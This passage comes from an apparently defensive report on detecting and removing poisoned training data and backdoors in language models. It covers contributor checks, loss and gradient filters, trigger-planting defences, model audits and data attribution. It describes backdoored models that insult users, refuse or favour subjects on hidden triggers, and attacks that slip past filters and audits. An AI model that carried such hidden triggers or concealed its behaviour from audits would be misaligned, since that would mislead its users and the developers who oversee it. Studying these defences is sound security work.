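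Spot checks work best on people who contribute a lot. Suppose one of InstructGPT's 40 labelers had falsified 100 of her 318 demonstrations, and a reviewer reread ten of the 318 at random. The chance that at least one of the ten would be false is about

> 1 − (218 / 318)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

Checking ten demonstrations from each labeler would mean reading 400, or about 3% of the set. The reviewer would still have to recognise a false answer. If 100 accounts had each submitted one bad example, she would have to read nearly everything to find them all. A low cap on submissions per account therefore makes spot checks less effective, because it forces an attacker to spread bad examples across more accounts.

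If several people rate the same replies independently, the honest raters can outvote a dishonest one. OpenAssistant collected three rankings for each set of replies, but its developers didn't test whether this would defeat a dishonest rater. Adding two rankings for each of InstructGPT's 33,207 comparison prompts would have required over 66,000 more. A developer could save money by repeating only a sample of the rankings, with extra attention to answers about companies, products and politicians, where an attacker has most to gain. If the majority always wins, though, the assistant may lose minority views that deserved more weight.

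Provenance records let a developer who finds a bad example remove everything else from the same person, though they don't stop bad examples from getting in. Wan and colleagues name provenance as a subject for future work. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining it with checks on the data and on the finished model, but both papers' suggestions are recommendations rather than test results.

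Developers should probably keep these records separate from the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising tags and templates that reveal an example's source before mixing data from several sources. Otherwise the model might learn to show a hidden trait only when it sees the tag. They haven't tested this.

A fixed dataset version is a saved copy of the exact data used to train a model. It doesn't block an attack either, but it lets the developer retrain without the suspect records and check whether the problem goes away.

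A company that trains every few months can delay using new data, which gives people time to look for odd accounts. But the delay makes the data staler, which matters most to a company like Cursor. In describing its training, Cursor doesn't mention trying a delay as a defence.

### Removing the examples that surprise the model

Wan and colleagues tested a filter based on loss, which is high when a model gives the recorded answer a low probability. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through data that contained 100 wrongly labelled James Bond examples. Then they removed the examples with the highest loss.

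Removing the top 6.3% got rid of half the bad examples. After retraining on the rest, the model misjudged 35.2% of the test texts, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0 points.

The filter discarded 6.3% of the roughly 5,000 training examples, or about 315. Only 50 of those were bad, so about 265 good examples were lost. At one minute each, a reviewer could read all 315 in a little over five hours and put the good ones back. Wan and colleagues didn't test this, but it might recover some of the lost accuracy.

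The filter depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss.

| Training before measuring the loss | Share of the data to remove to catch half the bad examples |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two passes | 6.3% |
| Six passes | 53.2% |

Before instruction tuning, the model gives nearly every example a low probability, so the bad ones don't stand out much. After two passes through the data, it has learned the common patterns but not the exceptions, so the bad examples stand out more. After six, it has learned the exceptions too and gives the false labels a high probability. The filter then does slightly worse than removing half the data at random, which would catch half the bad examples.

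Wan and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which examples they had planted. A developer who doesn't know whether there has been an attack can't tell when the filter works best, or how much data is worth giving up.

Correctly labelled poison is harder for both a loss filter and a reviewer to find, because the label fits the text. The filter might still catch some of these examples, since Wan and colleagues picked favourable texts that a model tended to classify as unfavourable, but they report the filter's results only for wrongly labelled examples.

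A strict loss filter also removes legitimate but difficult examples, such as sarcastic reviews or requests in an unusual dialect. The assistant may then get worse for people who write that way, even if its average accuracy hardly changes.

A newer filter, GradSentry, is based on how each example would change the model rather than how wrong the model was about it. It computes the adjustment that training on one example would make and measures how evenly that adjustment spreads over different directions. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that poisoned examples produce more evenly spread adjustments, and that filtering on this basis removes them across several datasets and kinds of attack without making the model less useful. However, computing a separate adjustment for every example can take a lot of memory, and the experiments cover only supervised training.

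### Can a language model find the bad examples?

A language model can check far more training data than a person can. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read questions with their reasoning and answers, and marked any that were logically inconsistent. The researchers found it hard to tell false alarms from real poison unless they already knew what the attack looked like, and they say time and cost would limit this check on large datasets.

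Draganov and colleagues showed that even full knowledge of an attack may not be enough to stop it. They had a model write short answers to Alpaca's 52,000 prompts while favouring a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and removed any answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. Models trained on them still became much more likely to name the United Kingdom when asked about their favourites.

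The researchers tried 11 defences on data of this kind, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured, and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer. They also trained a classifier on known examples from five datasets, one clean and four poisoned. It identified the right dataset only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

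Draganov and colleagues confirmed that two filters, a language model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies, still stop more conventional poisoning. They describe a common impression that checks on datasets could prevent these attacks, citing 2025 guidance from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation. Their own result suggests that a developer also needs other protection.

The attack builds on subliminal learning, which had seemed to work only between models with the same base. This version worked from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its strength varied a good deal. In another test, a preference for Ronald Reagan took hold 96% of the time in Qwen3-14B but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

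A more important limitation is that every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The attack therefore threatens a developer who downloads a whole synthetic dataset more than one who takes a few examples from each of many people. For the same reason, a cap on each source should help more here than against the attacks of Souly and colleagues, where a small fixed number of poisoned examples was enough.

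Instead of rewriting a contributor's answer, developers can discard it and have a trusted model answer the request from scratch. Olmo 3's developers did this with WildChat, though not for security. Replacing the answers should remove anything hidden in them. But the contributors' requests stay in the data, developers depend on the model that writes the new answers, and human writing that might have added variety is lost.

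### Changing how the model trains

Wan and colleagues also tried training the model less. Poisoned examples tend to take longer to learn than ordinary ones, so a developer can stop training when the model has learned most of its tasks but has not fully learned the poisoned examples. A lower learning rate has a similar effect.

| Defence | Test texts misjudged | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
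| None (ten passes) | 92.8% | – |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5 points |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0 points |

Stopping training early also saves computing time, which few other defences do. But it won't work against every attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German on cue after OpenAI's service trained it on each example only once.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. The developer plants harmless triggers of her own, such as the letters "mn", each paired with a string of nonsense words. She then inserts these triggers into 128 examples that she has checked by hand, and trains the model to give the normal answer instead of the nonsense. This also disables the attacker's unknown trigger, because the model has learned to handle it in partly the same way as hers.

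Kim and Lee tested the method on Alpaca after replacing 20% of it with bad examples. They used four kinds of trigger and taught the models either to insult people or to refuse to answer. The table shows their results for insults triggered by a fixed sentence in the prompt. "Correct" means the share of ordinary requests that the model answered properly, according to GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama2-7B: attack works | Llama2-7B: correct | Qwen3-8B: attack works | Qwen3-8B: correct |
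|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.4% | 57.8% | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| Poisoned data | 96.3% | 50.9% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| Poisoned, then 128 clean examples | 91.3% | 52.3% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| Poisoned, with planted triggers | 0.5% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 78.0% |

More training on clean examples barely helped, but the planted triggers cut the attack's success rate to below 4% in all the main tests. The second stage took under an hour on four A100 graphics processors, on top of five to eight hours for the instruction tuning.

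The method seems fragile, though. On a smaller Qwen model that had learned to insult people, planting four triggers kept the attack's success rate at or below 0.5%. With six, the attack succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time, perhaps because the model had learned to respond differently to anything unusual. A developer with no known attack to test against would struggle to choose the right number of triggers.

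The tests also poisoned 20 per cent of Alpaca, or more than 10,000 examples, which is far more than most contributors could supply. Kim and Lee didn't study several attackers using different triggers at once. Their main results don't show how much the method harms performance when the data is clean, which is presumably the usual case.

A defence can create its own trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers take bad training examples and add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and behaves normally without it. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of an assistant cheating on its grading criteria. When they trained Qwen3-8B on these examples alone and then gave it the same instruction with other questions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to people's interests. When 80% of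 the training data was clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, close to the model's rate before this training.

### Testing the finished model

A developer who missed the poison in the data may still be able to find its effects. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for attacks that change an ordinary task for every user, such as the poems that mentioned Guatemala. Their audit compares the tuned model with the model it started from:

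1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their predictions for the next word differ most.
2. It collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words that the tuned model keeps repeating but the original never uses.
3. It raises an alarm if such a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers.

The researchers tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It identified the right task in 56, but the attack had mostly failed in about half of the 108. Of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the audit caught 45. It wrongly flagged only one of 30 clean models, where the harmless phrase "make sure" kept appearing.

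Speed is another advantage. Generating the tuned model's answers takes a little over two minutes per task on one H100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes for three tasks. If all 141 tasks are checked, the whole audit takes about 31 times as much computing and gives worse results, with false alarms on 21 of the 30 clean models.

But the audit has to include the poisoned task in its list. When the researchers left that task out, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when they tuned the models on more harmless tasks from the same collection. With 20 such tasks it correctly reported 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100, at most two. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, for about three times the work. An attacker who only wanted a brand name in one answer out of ten would stay well below the 60% threshold. Outsiders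 also can't run this audit on ChatGPT without access to the model it started from.

A scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack* looks for unknown trigger phrases. It has a model generate text freely, in the hope that the text will repeat some of the bad examples the model memorised, and then searches that text for likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant advance, tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but warns that it works mainly on fixed phrases and comes with no guarantee.

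*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose hidden behaviour appeared when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated had anything to do with the trigger. This broad theme was a harder test than the fixed phrases the scanner was mainly designed for.

Draganov and colleagues also questioned their poisoned models directly and had an automated auditor interview them. These audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they worked less well when the model showed its preference only after a password.

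### Tracing a fault back to the data

Once a developer has found bad behaviour, they need to find the training examples that caused it. Researchers usually test tracing methods on poisoned examples they planted themselves because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, real datasets don't come with a list of the harmful examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead traced a fault that nobody had planted.

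OLMo 2 is an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3. After training on comparisons, it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless condition, such as a 50-word limit, but refused without the condition. Xiao and Aranguri found comparisons in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Software had produced these comparisons by collecting answers from 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them.

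To rank all 378,341 comparisons, the researchers looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each comparison, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They did the same for harmful requests, subtracting the activations for the old refusal from those for the new compliant answer. The score of a comparison was then

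> score = (*b* · *d*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*d*‖)

where *b* is the average difference for the bad behaviour and *d* is the difference for that comparison. The score is close to 1 if the comparison pushes the model in the same direction as the fault, and close to −1 if it pushes the opposite way.

They removed the 30,000 highest-scoring comparisons, about 8% of the set, and retrained the model. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63%, to 2.9%. When they instead kept those comparisons but swapped the better and worse answers, the rate fell by 78%, to 1.7%. Retraining makes this evidence convincing, and it was possible because OLMo's developers had published the exact data and saved the model from before this stage. A company that keeps fixed dataset versions could do the same in private.

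Ranking the comparisons cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on training adjustments and $500 for having a language model judge them all. These prices exclude retraining. Xiao and Aranguri checked only one behaviour this thoroughly because each test of a change to the data required another training run.

Other tracing methods estimate an example's influence without retraining, but their estimates can mislead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed the data or changed its weight. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found examples that made models more or less misaligned, but the most influential ones differed from model to model. A high estimate therefore justifies inspecting an example and retraining without it, but not accusing the person who wrote it.
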